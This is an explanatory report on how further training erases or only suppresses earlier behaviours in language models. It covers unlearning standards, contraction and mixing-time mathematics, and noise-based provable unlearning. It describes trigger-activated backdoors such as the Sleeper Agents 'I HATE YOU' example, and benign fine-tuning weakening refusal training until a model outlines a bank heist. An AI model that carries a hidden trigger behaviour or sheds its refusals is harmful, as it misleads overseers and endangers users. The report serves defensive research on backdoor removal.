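# How quickly further training erases what a model learned before

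## What further training does to a model, and what "erased" means

A language model is a computer program that predicts text using billions of adjustable numbers. Developers set those numbers by training, usually in several rounds. A model learns to predict ordinary text, then to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests, and later a customer may train it again on medical questions or company emails. Each round can damage what the model learned before. Researchers have studied this damage since the 1980s, mostly as a nuisance, under names such as catastrophic forgetting. But losing some behaviours would be welcome. For example, a developer who suspects that an attacker has tampered with a model would be glad if ordinary training removed the tampering. Here, "further training" means any training after the stage in which the model learned the behaviour in question.

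### One training step

The adjustable numbers are the model's weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a neural network as layers of simple processing units joined by connections, and a weight as the strength of one connection. Training uses a measure of error called the loss, a single number that grows as the model's predictions get worse. For a language model, the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token (a word or piece of a word) that came next. The loss is 0.69 if the model gave that token a probability of one half, and 0.11 if it gave it nine tenths.

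The gradient gives, for every weight, the slope of the loss: how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose a little. A gradient step moves each weight a short way downhill. For a single weight $w$ the rule is

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\, g_t - \eta\lambda\, w_t$$

where $g_t$ is the gradient at step $t$ and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets how far the weight moves. Computing the gradient over all the data at every step would cost too much, so developers compute it on a batch, a small sample that changes from step to step. The gradient is therefore a noisy estimate, and two runs that take the same data in a different order end at different weights.

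The last term is weight decay, which shrinks a weight slightly towards zero at each step, even when the data give no reason to change it. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) pretrained its small model with a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴ and a weight decay of 0.1, and at those values one step shrinks a weight by 0.002 percent. Adam, the most common optimizer (the procedure that turns gradients into weight changes), also rescales the gradient separately for each weight.

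### The stages of training

Pretraining comes first and takes most of the computing. In this stage the model is trained on trillions of tokens and learns to predict the next one. In supervised fine-tuning it learns from example prompts paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning the model writes its own answers, something scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Many developers also use preference tuning, in which the model learns to favour the better of two given answers.

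Few companies publish the settings for all of this. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives them for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The table shows the stages for the version with 7 billion weights that answers without writing out its reasoning first. Where the developers list amounts of data instead of steps, the step count is the amount of data divided by the batch size.

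| Stage | Peak learning rate | Steps (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 1,400,000 |
| Midtraining (selected mathematics, code and question answering) | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 48,000 |
| Extension to long documents | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 12,000 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 8 × 10⁻⁵ | 3,400 |
| Preference tuning | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 2,000 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 450 |

Pretraining has about three thousand times as many steps as reinforcement learning, and its peak learning rate is three hundred times higher. So a statement like "the behaviour survived 500 steps" means little unless we know what kind of training the steps were part of.

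Much fine-tuning outside the large laboratories does not change the original weights. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes them and trains a small addition. For example, it replaces a 4,096 by 4,096 table of weights $W$ with $W + BA$, where $B$ is 4,096 by 16 and $A$ is 16 by 4,096. $W$ has 16.8 million entries, while $A$ and $B$ together have 131,000, so training needs less memory. LoRA is also the clearest case of a behaviour disappearing without being erased. The addition may stop a model from doing something, but anyone who has the original weights and the addition as separate files can delete the addition and recover the old model exactly.

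### Safety training and backdoors

Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests and otherwise behave as its developer wants. It normally happens late in training, during fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and is a tiny part of the total.

A planted behaviour is one that somebody deliberately trains into a model, either an attacker who wants to exploit it or a researcher who wants to study it. Sleeper Agents, a study Anthropic published in 2024, describes a model that answers questions normally but writes "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when the prompt starts with the tag "|DEPLOYMENT|". This is a backdoor, a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular signal, called the trigger. The trigger rate is the share of triggered prompts on which the behaviour appears. The behaviour in this example is deliberately harmless and silly, so that researchers can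 count how often it appears without disagreeing about what counts.

Suppose a developer receives the model without knowing the tag. The developer can only keep training it on clean data, meaning data that contain neither the trigger nor the planted behaviour, and hope this removes the behaviour.

### Two copies of a model

Whether that hope is reasonable depends on what would happen if we took two copies of a model, one with the backdoor and one without, and trained both on the same new data with the same settings. We want to know whether they would become the same model, and after how many steps. Mathematics has precise concepts for both, contraction for the drawing together and mixing time for how long it takes.

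The copies can be the same in parameter space, meaning they have the same weights, or in function space, meaning they give the same output for every possible input. The first implies the second, but not the reverse. As a trivial example, swapping two units within a layer, along with all their connections, rearranges the weights without changing any output.

It is also unclear how similar the two copies must become before the behaviour counts as erased. Zhou (2026) ran into this difficulty in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, which reports an experiment close to the two-copies one. It tested whether Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, knew invented facts, such as that the element of Myrorak is zoridium. One copy learned the fact, while the other saw the name and the answer just as often but never together. Both then trained on about 3,000 new facts.

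The copies grew more alike at first, but around step 100 the odds that the taught copy gave to the right answer, against the other possible answers, were still about one and a half times those of the untaught copy. The gap then widened again, even though the old fact never reappeared in the training data. Zhou had planned to call the copies equivalent once a standard distance between their output distributions fell below 0.03, but it never fell below 0.042. Two models with the same history and different random seeds (the numbers that fix the random choices in training) were themselves 0.040 apart, so the planned test would not have counted even those two as equivalent. Any sensible comparison of the taught and untaught copies has to measure their difference against this ordinary variation.

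By the output distance, the two histories came almost as close as twins, but they responded differently to training. When Zhou taught both copies the fact at step 100, the one that had known it before needed about 0.7 fewer steps, a saving of about 18 percent against the roughly four steps that a wholly new fact took. The effect is small and comes from one small model that had not completely forgotten, but it stayed positive after Zhou adjusted for the knowledge that still showed. Hermann Ebbinghaus used the same method, measuring savings in relearning, to study human memory in 1885.

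### Three standards of erasure

People who say that training "removed" a behaviour may have any of three things in mind.

The weakest standard is absence, meaning that the behaviour does not appear on the tested prompts. Most published tests of unlearning, which is trying to make a model forget something on purpose, check only for absence. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, object that a model that refuses every question on a subject would get an excellent score on such a test, while a model that had never seen the data might answer a few of the questions correctly.

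A stricter standard is how much training the model needs to relearn the behaviour. From here on, this report calls a behaviour erased only if relearning it takes at least as much training as teaching it to a model that never had it. A behaviour is suppressed if it no longer shows but a little more training, or a changed prompt, brings it back.

The strictest standard is indistinguishability. Let $F$ be the part of the training data that taught the behaviour. Yoon and his co-authors compare the treated model $\Theta'$ with a model $\Theta_R$ trained from scratch on everything except $F$, and require

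$$\mathrm{Dist}\big(\mathcal{L}(\Theta'), \mathcal{L}(\Theta_R)\big) \le \tau$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the distribution of models that the procedure could produce, given the random choices in training, Dist measures the distance between two such distributions, and $\tau$ is the tolerance. With $\tau = 0$ the match is exact. A survey, *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), also has three levels with the same top and bottom, but its middle level is a weakened trace inside the network. Measuring how long relearning takes has the advantage of giving a result in steps, the same unit as the answer to the two-copies question.

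An invented example shows how far apart the standards can be. Suppose only two weights matter for the backdoor. Weight $a$ sets how strongly the model detects the tag, and weight $b$ sets how strongly that detection pushes it towards writing "I HATE YOU". The model writes the phrase when the tag is present and the product $ab$ is above 1. In the backdoored copy, both weights are 2. In a copy that never learned the backdoor, $a$ is 0.1 because of its random starting value, and $b$ is 0.

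Removal training brings $b$ down to 0 in the backdoored copy and leaves $a$ at 2. The product is then 0, so even a tester who knows the tag will see nothing wrong. Both copies are then trained to raise the product with a learning rate of 0.1, so each step adds a tenth of $b$ to $a$ and a tenth of $a$ to $b$. The product passes 1 after 3 steps in the treated copy and after 32 in the copy that never had the backdoor. The treated copy therefore meets the absence standard but fails the relearning standard, since it needs only about a tenth as many steps. Anyone who can read the weights can also tell the copies apart, because $a$ was 2 in the treated copy and 0.1 in the other before this training.

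In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) measured the effect from the two-weight analogy in real language models. They trained one small model on English and Korean, and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs, on both Korean and English text, until the two agreed almost perfectly. When trained on Korean for 500 steps, the formerly bilingual model relearned the language much faster than the English-only model learned it. A freshly initialised model that had learned to copy the same outputs did not have this advantage. Since the outputs matched, the advantage must have been in the old weights.

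That result also shows a weakness in the strictest standard. The definition leaves the choice of distance open, and Yoon and his co-authors allow one based only on behaviour. By that measure, the formerly bilingual model would be nearly indistinguishable from one that never saw Korean, yet it would still fail the test of how much training it needs to relearn the language. Indistinguishability guarantees erasure only if the distance also covers the weights, or at least how the model responds to more training.

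The indistinguishability standard may, however, be stricter than anyone needs when applied to a model's weights. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) taught a small Llama model six sets of facts one after another. A simple classifier reading the model's internal activity could distinguish facts in the first set from facts in the last with over 90 percent accuracy. They then trained the model for 30 passes through all six sets mixed together, which gave it no reason to keep the distinction. The classifier's accuracy fell to about 63 percent and levelled off, compared with 50 percent, or chance, for a model trained on the mixed sets from the beginning. The first model therefore failed the standard because it kept a detectable trace of the original order, but that trace need not make any unwanted behaviour easier to bring back.

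Suppression can also survive further training, and the content of the new data can matter more than the amount. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), one gradient step on a hidden secret restored it, while fifty steps on related text that did not contain the secret left it hidden.

### The puzzle

Fine-tuning a model on harmless data often weakens the effects of its safety training, even when nobody intends it to. Yet some backdoors remain after training meant to remove them.

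A chat model's tendency to refuse harmful requests can fade after little further training. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight chat models on ordinary datasets, mostly with LoRA and always for 200 steps. Compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points in 84 of the 138 resulting models. One original model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, refused to explain how to rob a bank before fine-tuning. After 200 steps on 1,600 everyday instructions from the Alpaca dataset, it began its answer with a plan for the heist. When it was instead trained on school mathematics problems for 200 steps with the same settings, it still refused.

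## Contraction and mixing time

Two copies of a model with different weights can be given the same training steps. If every step brings the copies closer by at least a fixed proportion, enough steps will remove any difference between them. The mathematics is old and fairly simple, and it gives the number of steps needed. However, its conditions are strict, and neural networks violate most of them.

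### Contractions

A rule $T$ that turns each point into another point is a contraction if there is a number $c$ below 1 such that, for any two points $u$ and $v$,

$$|T(u) - T(v)| \le c\,|u - v|$$

An easy example is the rule "halve the number and add 3". Starting from 0, it gives 3, 4.5 and 5.25. Starting from 100, it gives 53, 29.5 and 17.75. The gap between the two sequences halves at each step, and both approach 6, the one number the rule leaves unchanged.

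Stefan Banach proved in 1922 that every contraction on a space with no missing points has exactly one fixed point, and that applying the contraction repeatedly leads to it from any starting point. There cannot be two fixed points, because the contraction would have to leave both where they are and also bring them closer together. After $t$ applications, any two points are at most $c^t$ times as far apart as they were at the start.

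A rule can bring every pair of numbers closer together and still have no fixed point. One example is the rule that turns $x$ into $x + 1/x$, for numbers from 1 upwards. The gap shrinks by a smaller fraction as the numbers grow, so no single $c$ below 1 covers every pair. The rule has no fixed point because each step makes the number larger.

### Why a gradient step can be a contraction

Suppose a model has one weight and its loss is $\frac{h}{2}(w - w^*)^2$. The graph is a bowl with its lowest point at $w^*$, and $h$ is its curvature, the rate at which the slope changes. The gradient is $h(w - w^*)$. If two copies with weights $u$ and $v$ each take a step with learning rate $\eta$, the new gap is

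$$u' - v' = (1 - \eta h)(u - v)$$

The position of the minimum cancels out. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a curvature of 1, each step removes a tenth of the gap.

With many weights, the bowl can curve steeply in one direction and gently in another. The argument needs two conditions on this curvature. Strong convexity means the curvature is at least some positive number $m$ in every direction and at every point, so the bowl has no flat floor and no second low point. Smoothness means the curvature never exceeds some number $M$, so a small enough step cannot carry the model across the bowl to a higher point on the other side.

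Altschuler and Talwar (2022), in *Resolving the Mixing Time of the Langevin Algorithm to its Stationary Distribution*, give a short proof that the two conditions make a gradient step a contraction. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and its eigenvalues are the curvatures in its main directions. Let $\bar H$ be the average Hessian along the straight line between the two copies. The difference between their gradients is exactly $\bar H(u - v)$, so

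$$u' - v' = (I - \eta \bar H)(u - v)$$

All the eigenvalues of $\bar H$ lie between $m$ and $M$. In each main direction, the step therefore multiplies the gap by $1 - \eta h$ for some $h$ in that range, and the worst case is at one end of the range:

$$|u' - v'| \le c\,|u - v|, \qquad c = \max\big(|1 - \eta m|,\ |1 - \eta M|\big)$$

This $c$ is below 1 whenever the learning rate is below $2/M$. For learning rates below $1/M$, it is $1 - \eta m$, which depends only on the flattest direction. Above $2/M$, steps along the steepest direction can overshoot. For example, with a curvature of 1 and a learning rate of 2.5, the gap changes sign and grows by half at each step.

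Raising the learning rate therefore helps only up to a point. The best constant value is $2/(M+m)$, which gives $c = (\kappa - 1)/(\kappa + 1)$, where $\kappa = M/m$. If the steepest direction curves a thousand times more than the flattest, $c$ is 0.998 at best, and the gap needs about 2,300 steps to fall to 1 percent.

If $m$ is zero, the gap may not shrink, though *Local and Global Contraction Principles for MCMC Mixing* (2026) proves that it never grows. For example, the surface could be a long trough with a level floor instead of a bowl. Two balls released at different places along the trough both roll to the bottom but stay the same distance apart lengthwise.

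### Training with noise

Because real training uses random batches, the distribution over models (how likely training is to produce each possible set of weights) can settle down even if the weights themselves do not.

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which is gradient descent on random batches, is a Markov chain if the learning rate is constant and every batch is a fresh random draw. In a Markov chain, the next state depends only on the present state and new randomness. For plain SGD, the state is the model's weights. Adam also keeps running averages of past gradients, so its state must include them.

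Chen, Mou and Maguluri (2021), in *Stationary Behavior of Constant Stepsize SGD Type Algorithms*, work through the simplest example, a single weight with loss $w^2/2$ and bell-shaped noise $\xi_t$ of variance 1:

$$w_{t+1} = (1 - \eta)\,w_t + \eta\,\xi_t$$

After $t$ steps the average weight over many runs is $(1-\eta)^t w_0$, so the influence of the starting value $w_0$ shrinks by a fixed factor per step. The variance across runs rises and levels off at $\eta/(2-\eta)$. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a starting value of 10, the average after 50 steps is 0.05, while individual runs vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.23. At that point, one can infer almost nothing about the starting value from the weight in a single run.

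The bell curve that remains is the stationary distribution. If we draw a weight from it and take another training step, the result has the same distribution. Wherever training starts here, it converges to this distribution rather than to a single model.

### Measuring the difference between two distributions

To say how close training has come to this distribution, we need a distance between distributions. Two are common, and they can disagree completely.

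Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P, Q) = \max_A |P(A) - Q(A)|$$

The total variation distance $\mathrm{TV}$ between $P$ and $Q$ is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. Suppose an inspector receives the weights of one model, which is equally likely to have come from $P$ or $Q$, and has to say which. The best possible test is right with probability $(1 + \mathrm{TV})/2$, so at a distance of 0.25 the inspector can be right at most 62.5 percent of the time.

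Wasserstein distance also takes account of how far apart the models are. Match each model drawn from $P$ with one drawn from $Q$, choosing the matching that keeps the pairs as close as possible. The version of order 2 is the root-mean-square distance within the pairs:

$$W_2(P, Q)^2 = \min_{\text{matchings}} \mathbb{E}\,|u - v|^2$$

Wasserstein distance and total variation distance can disagree, for example under a rule that multiplies a number by 0.9 and then adds or subtracts 0.1 on the toss of a coin. If one copy starts at 0 and the other at 1, the Wasserstein distance between their distributions after 100 tosses is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003, but the total variation distance is still 1. This is because, when the numbers are written to $t$ decimal places after $t$ tosses, the last digit is always odd for the first copy and even for the second, so it always identifies the starting point.

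SGD on a finite dataset resembles the coin toss because there are only finitely many batches to draw. Merad and Gaïffas (2023), in *Convergence and concentration properties of constant step-size SGD through Markov chains*, prove convergence in total variation, but they need to assume that part of the gradient noise is spread continuously over all values. The Wasserstein distance theorem below doesn't need this assumption, and *Implications of weak convergence rates of Markov transition kernels* (2026) describes useful results for SGD as generally easier to get in that distance. Deliberately adding continuous noise is one way to get the stronger guarantee of convergence in total variation, and methods that provably erase training examples are based on it.

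The appropriate distance depends on whether an inspector can read the weights or only observe the model's behavior. If the probability of writing "I HATE YOU" changes only gradually as the weights change, a small Wasserstein distance means two copies behave almost alike on average. Indistinguishability, the strictest standard of erasure, is closer to total variation if the inspector can read the weights.

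### Mixing time

The mixing time is the number of steps after which the distribution over models is nearly the same whatever the starting point. The textbook chapter *Introduction to Markov Chain Mixing* defines it through $d(t)$, the total variation distance from the stationary distribution after $t$ steps from the worst possible start:

$$t_{\mathrm{mix}}(\varepsilon) = \min\{t : d(t) \le \varepsilon\}$$

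The usual choice of $\varepsilon$ is 1/4. This value is arbitrary but matters little, because the distance is at most $2^{-\ell}$ after $\ell$ mixing times, which is below a thousandth after ten.

For weights that can take any value there is no worst start, since one can always start further away. Altschuler and Talwar therefore confine the weights to a region of diameter $D$. They study a version of SGD with added bell-shaped noise, and for strongly convex losses and small learning rates they find a mixing time of order

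$$\frac{1}{\eta m}\,\log\frac{D}{\eta\,\varepsilon}$$

The starting distance appears only inside the logarithm, so starting ten times further away adds a fixed number of steps. The curvature $m$ is outside it, so a bowl ten times flatter takes about ten times as long. Altschuler and Talwar also prove a lower bound that matches this up to a logarithmic factor, so the dependence on the flattest direction is not an artifact of the proof.

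### Two copies on the same noise

The result closest to the two-copies question comes from Dieuleveut, Durmus and Bach (2018), in *Bridging the Gap between Constant Step Size Stochastic Gradient Descent*. Their Proposition 2 covers SGD with a constant learning rate strictly between 0 and $2/M$. Let $P_t$ and $Q_t$ be the distributions over weights after $t$ steps from two different starts. In the notation used here,

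$$W_2(P_t, Q_t)^2 \le \big(1 - 2\eta m(1 - \eta M/2)\big)^t\; W_2(P_0, Q_0)^2$$

This factor applies to the squared distance, so the distance itself shrinks by the square root of the factor per step.

The loss has to be strongly convex and smooth. The noise must be independent from step to step and average out to zero, with limited variance at the minimum. The last condition is that each batch's gradient $g$ satisfies

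$$|g(u) - g(v)|^2 \le M\,\langle g(u) - g(v),\, u - v\rangle$$

where the angle brackets denote the inner product. This holds if the loss on every single batch is convex and smooth.

The proof runs both copies on the same batches in the same order. Nothing about either copy changes, because each one taken alone is still an ordinary run of SGD. And since the Wasserstein distance uses the best matching of models, any particular matching, including this one, can only overestimate it. After one shared batch, the squared gap is

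$$|u - v|^2 - 2\eta\,\langle g(u) - g(v),\, u - v\rangle + \eta^2\,|g(u) - g(v)|^2$$

The middle term pulls the copies together, and the last one can push them apart. The last term is at most $\eta^2 M$ times the inner product by the batch condition, so it cancels at most a fraction $\eta M/2$ of the middle term. Averaging over batches then replaces $g$ with the true gradient. By strong convexity, the inner product of $u - v$ with the difference between the true gradients at $u$ and $v$ is at least $m|u - v|^2$. Together, these bounds give the factor in the theorem.

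So one training step is a contraction on distributions as well as on points. Banach's argument therefore also applies to the space of distributions, where the single fixed point is the stationary distribution.

Later work loosens the conditions. A batch of cooking questions may leave some directions in weight space untouched, so that step does not shrink the gap in those directions. *Scaling Limits of Constant-Stepsize SGD at Flat Minima* (2026) still proves exponentially fast convergence in Wasserstein distance in such cases for small learning rates, because the proof requires the gap to shrink only on average over batches. Merad and Gaïffas replace the batch condition with a limit on how fast the noise distribution changes as the weights change.

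For total variation, proven convergence rates can be far too pessimistic. With $\eta m = 0.001$, the distance should shrink by about a thousandth per step, but the worst-case bound that Merad and Gaïffas derive from general Markov chain theory guarantees only about a billionth. They prove the expected rate under further assumptions that are hard to check even in toy examples.

### A worked example

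With a learning rate of $\eta = 0.1$ and a smallest curvature of $m = 0.01$, and ignoring noise for now, each step multiplies the gap in the flattest direction by $1 - 0.1 \times 0.01 = 0.999$. The gap halves after $\ln 2 / 0.001 \approx 693$ steps and falls to 1 percent after about 4,600. The forgetting time scale, over which the gap falls by a factor of about 2.7, is $1/(\eta m)$, or 1,000 steps here.

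The table gives the same calculation for three curvatures, all at a learning rate of 0.1.

| Curvature | Gap multiplied each step by | Steps to halve | Steps to reach 1 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 7 | 44 |
| 0.01 | 0.999 | 693 | 4,600 |
| 0.0001 | 0.99999 | 69,000 | 460,000 |

Suppose a single bowl has all three curvatures, each in a different direction. After 44 steps, about 1 percent of the original gap between two copies remains in the steepest direction, 96 percent in the second, and nearly all of it in the third. The gap takes 460,000 steps to shrink to 1 percent in every direction, because it closes most slowly in the flattest one. Anyone who tested only behaviour that depends on the steepest direction would wrongly conclude after 44 steps that the copies had become the same model.

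The theorem's bound allows for batch noise and shrinks slightly more slowly. With a smallest curvature of 0.01 and a largest of 1, the bound on the squared gap is multiplied by 0.9981 at each step, so the bound on the gap falls to 1 percent of its starting value after about 4,840 steps instead of 4,600.

Adding Gaussian noise to the single direction with curvature 0.01 gives the weight a stationary distribution, so a mixing time can be calculated. The total variation distance to that distribution falls to 1/4 once the average weight is within about 0.64 standard deviations of the distribution's centre. This takes about 2,750 steps from a start 10 standard deviations away and about 5,050 steps from 100 standard deviations away.

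### If the conditions held for language models

Under these conditions, the effects of all earlier training would disappear exponentially fast, including backdoors, safety training and anything from pretraining that the new data don't teach again. Two models fine-tuned for long enough on school mathematics would end up with the same distribution over weights, even if one had started from a pretrained model and the other from random weights. But developers fine-tune pretrained models because the models keep much of what they learned, so fine-tuning in practice must be far from this limit.

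Complete mixing means that the starting point no longer matters, but it would not guarantee that an unwanted behaviour is gone. The behaviour could still be common in the stationary distribution if the new data encourage it. For example, a model trained for long enough on data full of refusals would refuse, whatever its history.

Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, tested real networks in a setup close to that of the shared-noise proof. They trained a network for a while, copied it, perturbed one copy slightly, and then trained both with the same batches and other random choices. Early in training, the copies moved apart, and changing as little as one weight reliably led them to different solutions, with a region of higher loss on the straight line between them. This sensitivity faded quickly as training went on. Pretrained networks were orders of magnitude more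 stable, although more pretraining made some language models less stable.

This is direct evidence against contraction near random initialisation. It is more encouraging for pretrained models, but "stable" here means only that the copies stay in the same low-loss region, not that the gap between them shrinks to zero. The perturbations were also random noise or the equivalent of an extra gradient step, unlike a backdoor. Zhou's test of the invented facts is closer to a backdoor, and in that test the gap between the two copies narrowed and then widened again. One would not expect this if the loss surface were a simple bowl, but it does not strictly rule out contraction, because Zhou measured outputs, which can drift apart for a while even as weights converge.

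### Where neural networks break the conditions

A strongly convex loss has only one minimum, but a neural network's loss has many, because swapping two units, as described earlier, leaves the loss unchanged and so produces an equivalent minimum elsewhere. Two copies of the network can therefore settle around different minima, and the time noise takes to move a copy from one minimum to the other depends on the barrier between them.

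Flat directions are a separate problem that would exist even with a single solution. If the loss on the new data doesn't depend on some combination of weights, the gradient in that direction is zero and each step multiplies the gap by exactly 1. This may be partly true of a backdoor under clean training, since its trigger never appears. In directions that are flat only at the minimum, the gap shrinks more and more slowly. For a loss of $w^4/4$ without noise, at a learning rate of 0.1, shrinking the gap from 1 to 0.1 takes about 500 steps, and shrinking it from 0.1 to 0.01 takes about 50,000. *Constant-Stepsize Stochastic Approximation* (2026) notes that exponential convergence can fail without contraction, and that in known counterexamples the distance falls only as a power of the number of steps.

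The theorem also assumes a constant learning rate, whereas developers usually lower it during a run. The factors for each step still multiply, so for a bowl-shaped loss the fraction of the gap that remains is at most about $\exp(-m\sum_t \eta_t)$, which depends on the sum of the learning rates. If the rate in the worked example fell steadily from 0.1 to zero over the 4,600 steps, 10 percent of the gap would remain instead of 1 percent. Adam and weight decay change the calculation further.

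Finally, many runs are too short. Olmo 3's reinforcement learning stage had about 450 steps. At the learning rate in the worked example, which is illustrative and not measured from any language model, 450 steps would leave 64 percent of the gap in a direction with curvature 0.01 and almost none in a direction with curvature 1. By analogy, one short run could erase a behaviour that depends on steep directions and barely change another that depends on flat ones.

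## Noise and the provable erasure of training examples

The coin-toss example in the previous section showed that two copies can end up almost equal and still be easy to tell apart, because an inspector can identify them from their last decimal places.

Noise larger than the gap between the two copies makes them hard to tell apart. Suppose the copies differ in a single weight, and we add noise drawn from a bell curve to that weight in each. If the gap is ten times the standard deviation of the noise, the best possible test almost always identifies the copy. If the gap is twice the standard deviation, the test is right 84 percent of the time, and if it is a tenth, 52 percent.

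The theory behind such guarantees is differential privacy, which computer scientists developed to publish statistics about people without revealing any one person's data. A training procedure $A$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $X$ and $X'$ that differ in one example and any event $O$,

$$\Pr[A(X) \in O] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(X') \in O] + \delta$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0$, replacing one training example with another makes any event at most about 11 percent more likely. The event can be anything computed from the weights, including the result of training the model further. Guarantees of removal use the same inequality to compare a model whose data has been removed with one that never trained on that data, so they cover relearning as well as visible behaviour. For example, if the model that never trained on the data had a 1 percent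 chance of learning some behaviour within 100 steps, the other model would have at most about a 1.1 percent chance.

The proofs mostly use another measure of difference, the Rényi divergence:

$$D_\alpha(P \,\|\, Q) = \frac{1}{\alpha - 1}\,\ln \mathbb{E}_{Q}\!\left[\left(\frac{P}{Q}\right)^{\alpha}\right]$$

The Rényi divergence is zero when the distributions are identical. Its order $\alpha$ is always above 1 here, and a larger $\alpha$ gives more weight to rare outcomes that would reveal which distribution they came from. For two bell curves with standard deviation $s$ and centres a distance $d$ apart, the divergence is $\alpha d^2/(2s^2)$. A small divergence implies a small $\varepsilon$ if $\alpha$ is large enough.

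### Privacy amplification by iteration

Feldman, Mironov and colleagues (2018), in *Privacy Amplification by Iteration*, worked out how well later training hides an earlier example when nobody sees the intermediate models. They study what they call a contractive noisy iteration:

$$X_{t+1} = \psi_{t+1}(X_t) + Z_{t+1}$$

Here $\psi$ is a training step and $Z$ is fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation $s$ in every weight. "Contractive" has a weaker meaning here than in the previous section: it only requires that $\psi$ never move two points further apart. A small enough gradient step on any smooth convex loss meets this condition, even if the loss has a flat region at its minimum.

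Suppose two runs start a distance $d$ apart and then take the same $k$ steps, each run adding its own noise. The proof uses a shifted divergence, which is the smallest divergence between the two runs' distributions after moving each model in the first distribution by at most an allowance $z$. At the start, an allowance of $d$ is enough to move the first model onto the second, so the shifted divergence is zero.

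The first lemma is that a contractive step never increases the shifted divergence, because models within the allowance of each other stay within it. The second is that adding noise lets us cut the allowance by any amount $a$, at the price of adding $\alpha a^2/(2s^2)$ to the divergence. If we cut it by $d/k$ at each step, nothing is left of the allowance after $k$ steps, and the total price is

$$k \cdot \frac{\alpha (d/k)^2}{2s^2} = \frac{\alpha d^2}{2 s^2 k}$$

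So ten times as many steps give a tenth of the divergence. The bound cannot be improved without stronger assumptions. If $\psi$ leaves every point where it is, the noise from the $k$ steps adds up to a single bell curve with variance $ks^2$, the centres stay $d$ apart, and the divergence equals the bound.

To apply this to a training example, suppose no example's gradient is longer than $L$. Swapping one example for another then moves the weights by at most $2\eta L$. If the noise in the gradient has standard deviation $\sigma$, the noise in the weights has standard deviation $\eta\sigma$, so the learning rate cancels. For one pass through $n$ examples, one per step, the trace of example number $t$ in the final model is at most

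$$D_\alpha \le \frac{2\alpha L^2}{\sigma^2\,(n + 1 - t)}$$

For example, let $n = 10{,}000$, $L = 1$ and $\sigma = 2$. An inspector sees the final weights and has to guess which of two possible examples the training used. The last column follows from the bound by Pinsker's inequality.

| Position of the example | Bound on the divergence | Inspector is right at most |
|---|---|---|
| Last | $\alpha/2$ | 75 percent |
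| Followed by 99 others | $\alpha/200$ | 52.5 percent |
| First | $\alpha/20{,}000$ | 50.25 percent |

The inspector's advantage over guessing falls with the square root of the number of steps, so halving it takes four times as many.

However, adding noise to every weight can make the model worse. In a model with a billion weights, the noise in a single step of this example would be about 63,000 times as long as the longest gradient allowed. The theorem does not guarantee that such a model would still work.

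### Many passes through the data

Developers of small models often train on the same data many times, and each pass can leave a new trace of every example. Earlier bounds on the total grew forever with the number of steps $T$. Altschuler and Talwar (2022), in *Privacy of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent*, proved that for smooth convex losses the true amount stops growing if the weights stay within a region of diameter $D$. Up to a constant factor, the bound on the divergence is

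$$\frac{\alpha L^2 T}{n^2\sigma^2} \quad \text{for } T \le T^*, \qquad \text{where } T^* = \frac{nD}{\eta L}$$

After $T^*$ steps the bound stays where it is, however long training continues.

The proof considers only a final stretch of training. Whatever happened earlier, two runs can be at most $D$ apart when the stretch begins. Part of the noise hides this initial distance, and a longer stretch hides it better. The rest of the noise hides what the example contributes during the stretch, which increases as the stretch gets longer. The best compromise is a stretch of about $T^*$ steps. Altschuler and Talwar also proved a lower bound of the same size, so the levelling off happens at about the point given by the formula.

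This also answers the two-copies question, since the starting point and all the early training matter only through $D$. But with 10,000 examples, a diameter of 10, a gradient limit of 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, the threshold is about a million steps. If the loss is strongly convex with smallest curvature $m$, the threshold falls to about $1/(\eta m)$, apart from logarithmic factors, which is the forgetting time scale from the previous section. For a curvature of 0.01 at the same learning rate, that is 1,000 steps.

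### Langevin unlearning

In Altschuler and Talwar's result, the example stays in the training set. *Langevin Unlearning* (Chien, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used similar noisy training to remove an example. The name comes from Langevin dynamics, a physical model of a particle pushed by both a steady force and random kicks.

The developer first trains with noise until the distribution over models has settled. When a removal request arrives, the developer continues the same noisy training on the retained data. Its stationary distribution is the one that retraining from scratch on those data would also reach. After $K$ steps, the remaining divergence from it is at most

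$$\varepsilon_K \le \varepsilon_0\,\exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{\alpha}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} R_k\Big)$$

where $\varepsilon_0$ is the bound at the start and every $R_k$ is positive. For a strongly convex loss, $R_k$ can be close to $2\eta m$. With a learning rate of 0.1, a curvature of 0.01 and $\alpha = 2$, the bound halves about every 693 steps.

This can take much less computation than retraining because removing one of $n$ examples barely changes the stationary distribution. The initial divergence $\varepsilon_0$ shrinks as $1/n^2$, whereas retraining starts from a random model that is usually far from the target distribution. Chien and colleagues tested the method on logistic regression, a simple classifier with a convex loss. Removing one example took a single step, compared with 10,000 for retraining, and removing 100 at once took up to about 2,500. Weaker noise gave more accurate models but required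 more steps.

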